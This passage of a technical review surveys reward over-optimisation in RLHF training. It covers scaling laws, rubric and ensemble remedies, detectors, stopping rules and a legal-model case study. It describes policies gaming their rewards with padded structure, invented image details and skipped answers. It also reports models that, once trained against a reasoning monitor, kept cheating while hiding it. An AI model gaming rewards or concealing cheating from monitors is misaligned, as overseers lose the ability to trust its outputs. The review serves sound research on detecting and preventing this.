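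Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction using the true error rate, which real users wouldn't know. When half the mathematics labels were wrong, neither the correction nor four other GRPO variants consistently beat plain GRPO, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. On the database queries, the corrected runs were 5.1 to 16.3 points behind, and one model did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

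Rechecking individual responses has worked better than applying one formula to all of them. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model described in the review, rechecks the responses that a rule-based grader rejects. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% longer, though nobody has reported how often it accepts wrong answers. It can't correct for a wrong answer key unless it can identify the right answer without one. Otherwise, someone has to check the labels, as Zhu and Kang did with the database queries, where one researcher proposed each correction and another verified it.

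## When the reward rises and quality falls

Researchers study over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, by comparing a proxy reward with a gold reward. The proxy reward is the score being optimised. The gold reward is a more trusted score used only for measurement, because researchers can't observe true quality directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the foundational measurements. This is a different Gao from the one behind the label-noise experiments. The paper starts from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

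### Telling it apart from similar failures

Over-optimisation and instability are different failures, but the first can lead to the second. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies, and training then collapsed. Because the cause was a flaw in the reward, a lower learning rate would probably only have delayed the collapse.

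In ordinary overfitting, the policy improves on its training prompts but not on new ones. A developer can check for this by running the training scorer on responses to new prompts. If that score also rises while the gold score falls, over-optimisation is the better description. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern on medical questions from outside the training data, but also describes the policy as overfitting its rubrics. Both descriptions are reasonable, because generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts, and a policy can overfit those criteria without memorising any prompt.

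Training reinforces whatever happens to score well, so a policy can over-optimise without working out how its grader operates and deliberately trying to fool it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) also leaves intent out of its definition of reward hacking, which requires only that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

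*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that answered a question about a chart correctly but supported its answer with visual details that were not in the image. The response alone isn't enough to tell whether the policy was being deceptive or had learned to write such details merely because they appeared in earlier responses that earned a high reward.

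### Why high scores attract overrated responses

A response can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Selecting for high scores therefore selects for both. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of a response with a given score:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

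If the two variances are equal, half of any high score is error. The table applies this to best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. The last column shows a different scorer, which is perfectly accurate except on one response in 1,000. Those responses have a quality of −2, but the scorer gives them 10.

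| Responses to choose from | Average winning score, random errors | True quality, random errors | True quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.07 |

With random errors, the gap between score and quality keeps growing, but quality never falls. A scorer with rare large errors does better at first and then much worse. Among 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and an overrated response always gets the highest score. Reinforcement learning can end up favoring overrated responses with fewer samples, because each time the policy produces one, training makes similar responses more common.

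An error in the proxy reward matters only if it changes which responses are selected. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Even very strong selection on this proxy can't lower quality, because the ranking of responses stays the same.

Training also moves the policy towards text unlike the reward model's training data. Suppose the medical answers in the preference data contain one to three safety warnings, and each extra warning makes an answer half a point better. A reward model can fit these labels perfectly by adding half a point per warning without limit. Now suppose a fourth warning adds nothing and each one after it makes the answer half a point worse. The reward model scores an answer with nine warnings 4 points higher than an answer with one, but the longer answer is actually 1.5 points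 worse. The reward model still fits every label, because none of the labelled answers had more than three warnings.

### How Gao and colleagues measured it

To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of these labels for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and plotted the policy's gold score.

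They measured how far the policy had moved by

d = √KL(policy, initial policy),

because KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The reinforcement learning runs used PPO, with no KL penalty except in one set of experiments. The researchers shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

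In both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d).

R is the gold score, and a and b are constants fitted to each setup (the paper calls them α and β). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

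### Where the peak lies

The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is

dR/dd = a − b × log d − b.

It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

At that distance a − b × log d equals b, so the gold score at the peak is b × d. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gold score there is 1.79.

| KL divergence (illustrative) | d | Gold score | Share of the peak |
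|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 2.24 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 10 nats | 3.17 | 1.71 | 95% |
| 20 nats | 4.48 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 40 nats | 6.34 | 1.66 | 92% |
| 80 nats | 8.96 | 1.10 | 61% |
| 148 nats | 12.18 | 0 | 0% |

The last column doesn't depend on a and b, because at k times the peak distance the formula always gives k × (1 − log k) times the peak score. Stopping at half the ideal KL therefore loses about 5% of the possible gain, and stopping at twice the ideal loses about 8%. At 7.4 times the ideal KL, the policy is back to the quality it started with.

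Gao and colleagues attribute the fact that a is smaller than the slope of the proxy score to selection for random error, and most of b to the policy leaving the reward model's training distribution.

### What changed the curve

In reinforcement learning, larger reward models helped by lowering b, while a stayed almost constant. A small change in b matters a lot because b appears in an exponent. In the illustration, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gold score at the peak from 1.79 to 3.09.

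More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though a and b changed less regularly than with model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times didn't improve it.

The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at nearly the same KL as that of a smaller policy, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. The researchers compared only these two policy sizes.

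In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given KL, but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect resembled stopping early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. The result is compatible with the claim in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the penalty prevents extreme over-optimisation, because a penalty can stop the policy before it goes far past the peak gold score without raising that peak.

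Their formula also suggests that collecting new labels during training helps. If a developer covers the same total distance in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the predicted gold score rises by b × d × log k. With the illustrative numbers, four rounds would raise it from 1.79 to 4.28. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises later work by Wolf and colleagues, which found that retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation but that each further round helps less.

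### Extensions of the law

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula used for reinforcement learning fit these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

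Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels give no information about any others. The most a policy can hope for is to pick the best of those 2M, which limits its average gain to about

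σ × √(2 log 2M).

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. A separate argument shows that the gain is at most σ × √(2 KL), regardless of the data. The two limits are equal when KL is about log 2M, so the researchers recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the dataset size.

Experiments testing the prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score rose in line with √(log M), even when random labelling reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The largest selection, the best of 8,192, corresponds to only 8 nats.

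*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with language models as judges. With one judge that had been trained for the task, the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 502 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. With an untrained version of that judge, the gold rating peaked at 542 and was still at that level at step 460. By then, the policy trained with the better judge had the lower gold rating. The paper cautions that the falling gold rating does not prove that humans would see a decline.

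### Rubrics for open-ended questions

Yang and colleagues show that grading against written criteria doesn't prevent over-optimisation. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini checked each response against a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to separate benchmark questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which made it too expensive to use on every training response.

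With the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions the gold score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%. Every late response in that run reached the length limit, so truncation may explain part of the fall, but the training judge still accepted the cut-off answers. It often accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected, while the reverse happened at most 3.1% of the time.

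Yang and colleagues argue that a judge with a fixed bias would shift its whole curve up or down and could not make the two curves diverge. This is right, but a judge's bias can also change as the responses change, so they examined the responses. The late ones consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

The remedy that gives the paper its name removes a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step and scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then earns no reward on steps where that criterion is removed. Removing about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. The peaks changed less, and the science score still fell 16.4 points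 from its peak, so the method mainly slows the decline. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) had already delayed the decline by refining rubrics using stronger and more varied responses.

### Refusing questions about images

Yao and colleagues trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also depended on how the response compared with a reference answer. A 235-billion-parameter model judged the results, partly by rating each trained model's responses against those it gave before reinforcement learning.

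| Model size | Change in judged quality, form only (10-point scale) | Change, reference answer included | Responses judged as hacking, form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | −0.98 | +0.21 | 42.6% |
| 32 billion | −0.64 | +0.22 | 18.3% |

The larger model exploited the form-only reward less often, but 54.9% of its responses were still worse than before training. Including the reference answer made the average change positive at all four sizes tested. Even then, 26.4% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses got worse.

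With the form-only reward, the 2-billion-parameter model's quality worsened steadily as its reward rose. This is an extreme case, because the reward favoured the wrong behaviour from the start and the model was at its best before this training began.

The paper also reports that hacking was more common than average among responses whose reward had risen, and concludes that reinforcement learning was creating new failures. But this measure doesn't show whether the earlier response to the same question had the same fault. The fall in quality relative to the starting model is better evidence for that conclusion.

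### The 1,302-step run

Verma trained a search agent on a reward that added points for a correct answer and for staying close to the retrieved text, and deducted points for extra tool calls, repeated searches and badly formed calls. The agent could score well on the other four parts even when its answer was wrong. In an invented example where a correct answer earns 1 point, a policy that answers 27% of questions correctly and averages 0.10 points on the other four parts gets an average reward of 0.37. If it falls to 20% correct but averages 0.30 on the other parts, its average reward rises to 0.50.

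In the real run, too, accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000, while the reward rose to about 0.50. At step 1,302 the responses became extremely long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

The table in Verma's book labels step 500 a real success, shows accuracy well down by step 1,000, and marks step 1,302 as the collapse. The failure therefore began as over-optimisation and ended as instability. Verma's introduction simplifies this to a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also says that the agent learned to search a lot, but the table shows about one query per question at step 1,000, as expected when the reward penalises tool calls.

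The repair was to multiply the behaviour points by a factor that depends on the answer's correctness score, F, which runs from 0 to 1:

reward = F + F × sigmoid(F) × behaviour points.

The factor is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully correct one. Verma reports that this stopped the exploitation.

### Limits of gold scores, peaks and KL

A gold model is itself a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labelled its data, but did not measure any gap between those labels and what people want. They also note that reward models may share errors. If the gold model overrates the same responses as the proxy, the gold curve will peak too late or not at all. If the gold model gives lower scores to a harmless change of style, the curve could show a decline where readers would see none.

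Quality also doesn't always peak and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n sampling and similar methods, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning always has a peak if b is positive, but training may never reach it. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak would be at about 66 million nats, so the gold score would rise throughout any real run. In the experiments on image generators in *MEND* (2026), held-out scores only flattened with one reward, but with another, every other evaluator's score collapsed. In Khatri and colleagues' long mathematics run, performance on held-out problems with checkable answers also levelled off without falling.

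KL is an imperfect measure of how hard a method has optimised. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses selects very strongly but adds only about 10 nats, far less than the 50 and 85 nats in Huang and colleagues' spoiled summarisation runs. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, which raises KL without any optimisation, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour greatly. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL.

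Comparing algorithms after the same amount of training can also mislead, because some may have optimised the reward less than others. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The judge classed 48–53% of GRPO's responses as hacking, compared with 67–68% for RLOO, another method without a critic. They recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, GRPO was the slowest to raise the reward, at least in the 2-billion-parameter runs, so it may simply have optimised the bad reward less.

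## How over-optimisation is detected during training

Reward model scores do not show whether the responses deserve them. Suppose every response from two policies scores 4.0, but one policy gives good answers and the other uses a phrase that the reward model overrates. The two score distributions are identical, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the policies. Detecting over-optimisation requires other information, such as the text of the responses, the internal state of a network, a second scorer, verified answers or human judgement.

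Human evaluation is the most trusted way to detect over-optimisation, but developers usually lack it while a run is in progress. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) notes that, as a result, a policy can exploit its reward model while the loss and reward curves look normal. The curves can also look normal when the training code has a bug. In one case Bajaj describes, a line of TRL's GRPO code replaced each token's probability ratio with an average over the whole response during a KL correction. The loss kept falling, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's specification.

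### Score tails, length and format

One simple check compares the policy's scores with the scores of the responses in the preference data. If most of the policy's responses score higher than almost anything the labellers saw, the reward model is extrapolating. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters scored in the upper tail of the preference data on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, but in the normal range on requests for help. Consistent with this, many policies from that stage of the project answered every remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as to seek therapy.

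The labels partly explain this. For harmlessness, crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but little about what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. A policy that has really improved can also score above its preference data, so a high score doesn't prove a fault. The policy and the preference data must also be compared on the same kinds of prompts, because a reward model's zero point can differ between prompts.

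Bai and colleagues also noticed that the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This is expected for small changes to a policy, because the divergence then behaves roughly like a squared distance. They hoped that such regularities would help to reveal unexpected behaviour. A sudden departure from this relationship is therefore a reason to read samples, but they did not test it as a warning sign.

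Response length, the number of headings and the share of responses in the required format are easy to log, but it is harder to tell whether the scorer rewards changes in them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a method by Shihab and colleagues, Evaluator Stress Tests, that measures this directly. The developer takes responses from the current policy, changes only the formatting in one copy and damages the content in another, then scores both. If removing the headings lowers the score by 1.0 points and deleting the key fact lowers it by 0.2, the reward depends mostly on layout. The test requires extra scoring runs and covers only the features that the developer thinks of changing.

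### Reading responses

A random sample of responses usually reveals common exploits but can easily miss rare ones. If 1% of responses contain an exploit, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one, and a reader needs about 300 for a 95% chance. Sorting by score helps because responses that use a high-scoring exploit appear near the top. If 20 of 2,000 responses use the exploit and those 20 score highest, the first response on the sorted list contains it.

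A language model can read far more responses than a person can. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares six models from five families as detectors and examines whether their performance is stable across datasets from different research groups. Stability matters because a new run may produce an exploit that looks unlike any known one. A developer can test a detector beforehand by planting exploits in ordinary responses and counting how many it finds.

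A monitor's verdict should probably not be part of the reward. According to the survey, Baker and colleagues detected cheating on coding tasks better from a model's written reasoning than from its actions alone. When they made the monitor part of training, the models could keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) also warns that interventions during training encourage cheating that detectors miss.

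### Detectors that use hidden states

Miao and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, look for over-optimisation inside a reward model. Their reward model has an information bottleneck. One network turns each response into a vector with some random noise, and a second turns the vector into a score. Training maximises

preference fit − β × KL(distribution of the vector, standard normal distribution),

where β is a separate coefficient from the one in PPO. The second term makes it costly to store information in the vector, so details that don't help to predict the labels tend to drop out.

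The detector, called the Cluster Separation Index, takes three steps. The code groups the policy's responses into clusters according to their vectors. For each cluster, it measures the distance d from the centre to the nearest response written by the model before reinforcement learning. It then multiplies each distance by the number of responses n in the cluster and adds up the results:

CSI = n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + … 

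For example, 1,000 responses in one cluster at a distance of 0.2 give an index of 200. If 50 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 6, the index becomes 950 × 0.2 + 50 × 6 = 490, so moving 5% of the responses more than doubles it. The index also grows with the number of responses, so the sample size has to stay fixed.

Miao and colleagues trained one policy against an ordinary reward model and measured its responses in InfoRM's vector space. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. It was much lower throughout for a policy trained against InfoRM. To check whether the outlying responses were bad, the researchers asked GPT-4 to identify over-optimised responses, using a description of typical faults that included excessive caution and meaningless repetition. Most of the responses it identified were far from those written before training.

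The method needs a reward model with a bottleneck, so a developer who trains against an ordinary one must build a second one for monitoring. It also requires fresh responses to a test set, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge some delay in detection. Distance measures novelty rather than harm, so a useful new behaviour could also raise the index. The follow-up *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared several distance measures. Only the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the data normally varies in each direction, clearly separated exploiting responses from normal ones. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's vector space were not a reliable sign of exploitation.

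Other detection methods use the policy's internal activations. The survey describes a later finding by Miao and colleagues that the size of the activations in the policy's final layer drops sharply during over-optimisation. Tracking this takes little extra compute because the policy already computes those activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers on features extracted from a model's activations. The classifiers often signalled the exploit before it appeared in the final output, but the experiments used only one benchmark and a few models.

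*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* uses the policy's hidden states to help prevent over-optimisation but does not detect it. At each step, the reward model receives the policy's last-layer states along with the response, and a small part of the reward model is trained on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. In two settings, its accuracy on test preferences ended at 77.4% and 78.6%, compared with 72.3% for the frozen reward model. However, these pairs add no human judgement, so if an exploit already gets the highest score, it becomes the preferred example. The average reward also becomes harder to interpret, because the reward model changes during the run and gives higher scores than the frozen one.

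### A second reward model trained on other data

Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They trained seven policies, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the first reward model and used the second only for measurement. They repeated the experiment with reward models of different sizes. In every case the two scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the second model giving lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

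A simple decomposition shows what the gap can reveal. Let q be the true quality, s an error that both reward models share, and u₁ and u₂ the errors peculiar to each:

training score = q + s + u₁

second score = q + s + u₂.

Training against the first score can raise q, s and u₁, but it has no systematic effect on u₂. If q, s and u₁ each rise by 1, the training score rises by 3, the second score by 2 and the true quality by 1. The gap between the two scores grows by only 1, although the training score overstates the improvement by 2. The shared error, s, cancels out of the comparison, so a bias common to all the labellers would produce no gap. Bai and colleagues call their test inconclusive for this reason.

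The test also makes over-optimisation easier, because each reward model learns from only half the comparisons. An uneven split gives more data to the reward model used for training but makes the other noisier. Since reward models have different zero points, a developer should compare how much each score has changed on the same prompts rather than the raw averages.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

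An ensemble uses several reward models at once. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tested three ways of combining their scores. For example, four members might score a response 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.0, while the fifth has a flaw and scores it 7.0.

| Combined score | Formula | Result |
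|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the five | 3.80 |
| Worst case | lowest of the five | 2.90 |
| Variance penalty | mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.52 |

The mean still rewards the flaw, while the other two remove the benefit. A rise in the variance is also a useful warning, since it means the policy is producing responses on which the members disagree.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold standard, as Gao and colleagues had, but flipped 25% of the preference labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling and small reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. Over-optimisation did not appear in either setting when they used the ensemble's lowest score or its mean minus a variance penalty, but it did appear with noisy labels when they used the mean alone. In PPO,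 the first two methods reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it until they were combined with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

The label flips in these experiments were random. A common preference for long answers would reach all five members, and none would disagree. If every member gives a padded answer 7.0, the mean and the minimum are both 7.0 and the variance is zero. More members don't solve this. If each member's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation c, the average of k members has an error variance of

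v × (c + (1 − c) / k).

With c at 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6v, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.5v. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its theory between errors that make judges disagree, which averaging cancels, and shared errors that depend on the response, which remain exploitable.

Experiments support the objection. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members were pre-trained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not stop some exploits, because all their members made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training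 it kept rising while the answers became less accurate.

Pre-training each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, and even ordinary ensembles need extra compute to train or run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, in which the members share one large network but have separate scoring layers or small add-on modules. In one comparison it cites, the add-on modules worked better than scoring layers alone, which is plausible because members with more in common should share more errors.

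An ensemble of reward models is less useful for detecting over-optimisation when it also supplies the reward. If the reward penalises disagreement among the models, training favours responses that the models score similarly, whether or not those scores are accurate. A developer can leave one model out of the reward and use it only for measurement.

### Held-out tasks and human comparison

Tasks with verified answers avoid the reward model's errors. They revealed the fault in Zhu and Kang's wrong-label runs and in Verma's search agent. They are easy to repeat but measure only part of what a chat assistant should do. For example, a policy can become more sycophantic without losing accuracy in mathematics.

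Bai and colleagues describe human comparison as the rigorous test. Developers save snapshots of the policy during training, including the first, and crowdworkers compare the snapshots' responses, so the test doesn't rely on a reward model. Such comparisons are slow and expensive, so the researchers used split data for much of their study. It takes about 400 comparisons for a 55% win rate to be two standard errors above 50%. If the people who supplied the training labels also judge the snapshots, they may bring the same bias to both, as in Ziegler and colleagues' work on copied summaries. New judges with more precise instructions would be a stronger check.

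Human comparisons of late snapshots can also improve the reward model. Bai and colleagues' earlier data contained few high-scoring responses, so they added comparisons of their best policies' responses and trained new reward models. However, comparisons used to train the reward model are no longer an independent measurement.

### A stopping rule tested in simulation

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stops a training run when the held-out evaluation score falls twice in a row. The program then keeps the best checkpoint and frees the processors for other jobs.

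The published test used simulated training jobs. Each simulation had 200 jobs, 80% of them RLHF. The researchers gave 60% of the RLHF jobs an evaluation score that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. The other RLHF jobs kept improving, with some noise. In the table, precision is the share of stopped jobs that were over-optimising, and recall is the share of over-optimising jobs that the rule stopped.

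| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two declining evaluations (EvalStop) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every RLHF job at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last column as the false-alarm rate on healthy RLHF jobs. A rule that stops every RLHF job should therefore have a rate of 100%, but its listed rate is 64.5%. That figure makes sense if the denominator also includes the simpler fine-tuning jobs, which the rule never stops. EvalStop's rate on healthy RLHF jobs alone would then be 1.5 / 64.5, or about 2.3%.

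The results depend on how noisy the evaluations are and how often they are run. When the standard deviation of the evaluation noise was 0.05, precision was 91.3% and recall was 88.9%. At 0.12, they fell to 81.1% and 69.6%. Evaluating after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned compute, while evaluating after every 15% saved 9.9% and after every 30% saved less than 1%. With evaluations every 15%, a run that peaks at 65% may show its first decline at 75% and its second at 90%, when little compute is left to save.

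Real runs are likely to cause more false alarms, because healthy runs often level off. If the true score is constant, random noise puts three successive evaluations in declining order one time in six. Over six evaluations, the rule would stop such a run about half the time. Counting only scores clearly below an earlier level would avoid many of these alarms. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is a replay of the rule on real training records.

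### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately trained a model on a bad reward while logging the truth beside it. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks. The reward combined three surface features:

proxy = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length.

The code measured each feature in standard deviations from the starting model's average. A separate true reward, which had no effect on training, gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer in the required form. Over the second half of the 476 steps, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

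Most of that collapse does not show up in the true reward. Before training, the model answered 90.0% of questions and was right on 50.0% of all questions, so it was wrong on 40.0% and its true reward was 0.10. After training, it answered 10.9% and was right on 7.2% of all questions, for a true reward of 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 points but the true reward fell by less than 0.07, because wrong answers disappeared along with correct ones.

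Sahoo and Shenk calculated two diagnostics from these records. The first is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of 128. It ended at −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero because the standard error at this sample size is about 0.09. The correlation was near zero for most of the run, so an observer could have rejected the proxy early for having little to do with correctness, but could not have used the correlation to tell when the collapse happened. A low correlation doesn't always indicate a problem. If a policy gets nearly every answer right, the true reward hardly varies, which leaves little for the proxy to correlate with.

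The second diagnostic is the regret gap:

regret gap = rise in proxy − α × rise in true reward.

The coefficient α converts true reward to the proxy's scale. The code fits it to the first tenth of training, assuming that proxy and true reward move together then. The gap ended at 1.097, meaning that the proxy had gained about 1.1 points with no matching gain in true reward. An observer could have seen from this that something was wrong, but the exact value is questionable because accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333 between steps 15 and 45, inside the fitting period, while the proxy rose. If the fitted α is negative, a later fall in true reward would shrink the gap instead of widening it.

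Simpler counts show that missing answer lines account for the whole fall in accuracy. The share of responses with an answer line fell from 0.900 to 0.109. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training, so its final accuracy was 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072. That increase is weak evidence of improvement, because only about 35 responses contained an answer.

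The length limit probably caused many of them. Responses grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to an average of 250 in the second half of training, close to the limit of 256. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, where the limit would cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell how much of the fall came from the limit and how much from a learned tendency not to answer. Testing the same model with a higher limit would help separate the two.

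An observer could have detected the failure within the first tenth of the run. Accuracy on the 84 questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45, so the EvalStop rule would have stopped training at step 45. The logged KL divergence at that step was only about 0.007. Tracking how many responses lacked an answer line and how many reached the length limit would have taken almost no extra work and needed no answer key.

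Two other checks failed. A score for how lawyerly a response looked depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also encouraged, so the score rose to near its maximum and stopped distinguishing between responses. A citation check accepted all 12 extracted case names, including "Boxx v. Long" five times, because it tested only whether each party's name had at least three letters. The experiment used one model, one seed and a reward designed to fail, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewards fail this way.

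### A monitoring routine

The most useful checks come before training. One is to run the scorer on correct short answers, padded answers, cut-off answers and empty ones. In the legal experiment, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 even when it was right, while the average response late in training scored about 1.0. Another check is whether the score correlates with quality among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. It also helps to put any required answer where the length limit can't remove it, and to stop rewarding extra length well below that limit.

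At this stage, the team sets aside the held-out prompts and the second scorer, and writes down the stopping rule. Evaluating the starting policy several times shows how much its scores vary by chance. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of dominant cheating varies substantially between recipes and even between repeated runs, so an earlier run can't supply a safe stopping step. Their simulator learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a range of onset times for a new recipe. They used it to choose an order of training tasks that allowed 96.6% longer training without cheating.

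| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Every step | Mean score before any penalty, and each part of the reward separately |
| Every step | Highest scores, and the share above the normal range of the preference data |
| Every step | Median length, responses at the limit, responses in the required format |
| Every step | KL divergence, ensemble disagreement if available, and the signals of instability |
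| About every 5% of the run | Second scorer and verified tasks, on fixed prompts with fixed sampling settings |
| About every 5% of the run | The 20 highest-scoring responses and 30 random ones, read by a person |
| A few times per run | Human comparisons with the starting policy and the best checkpoint so far |

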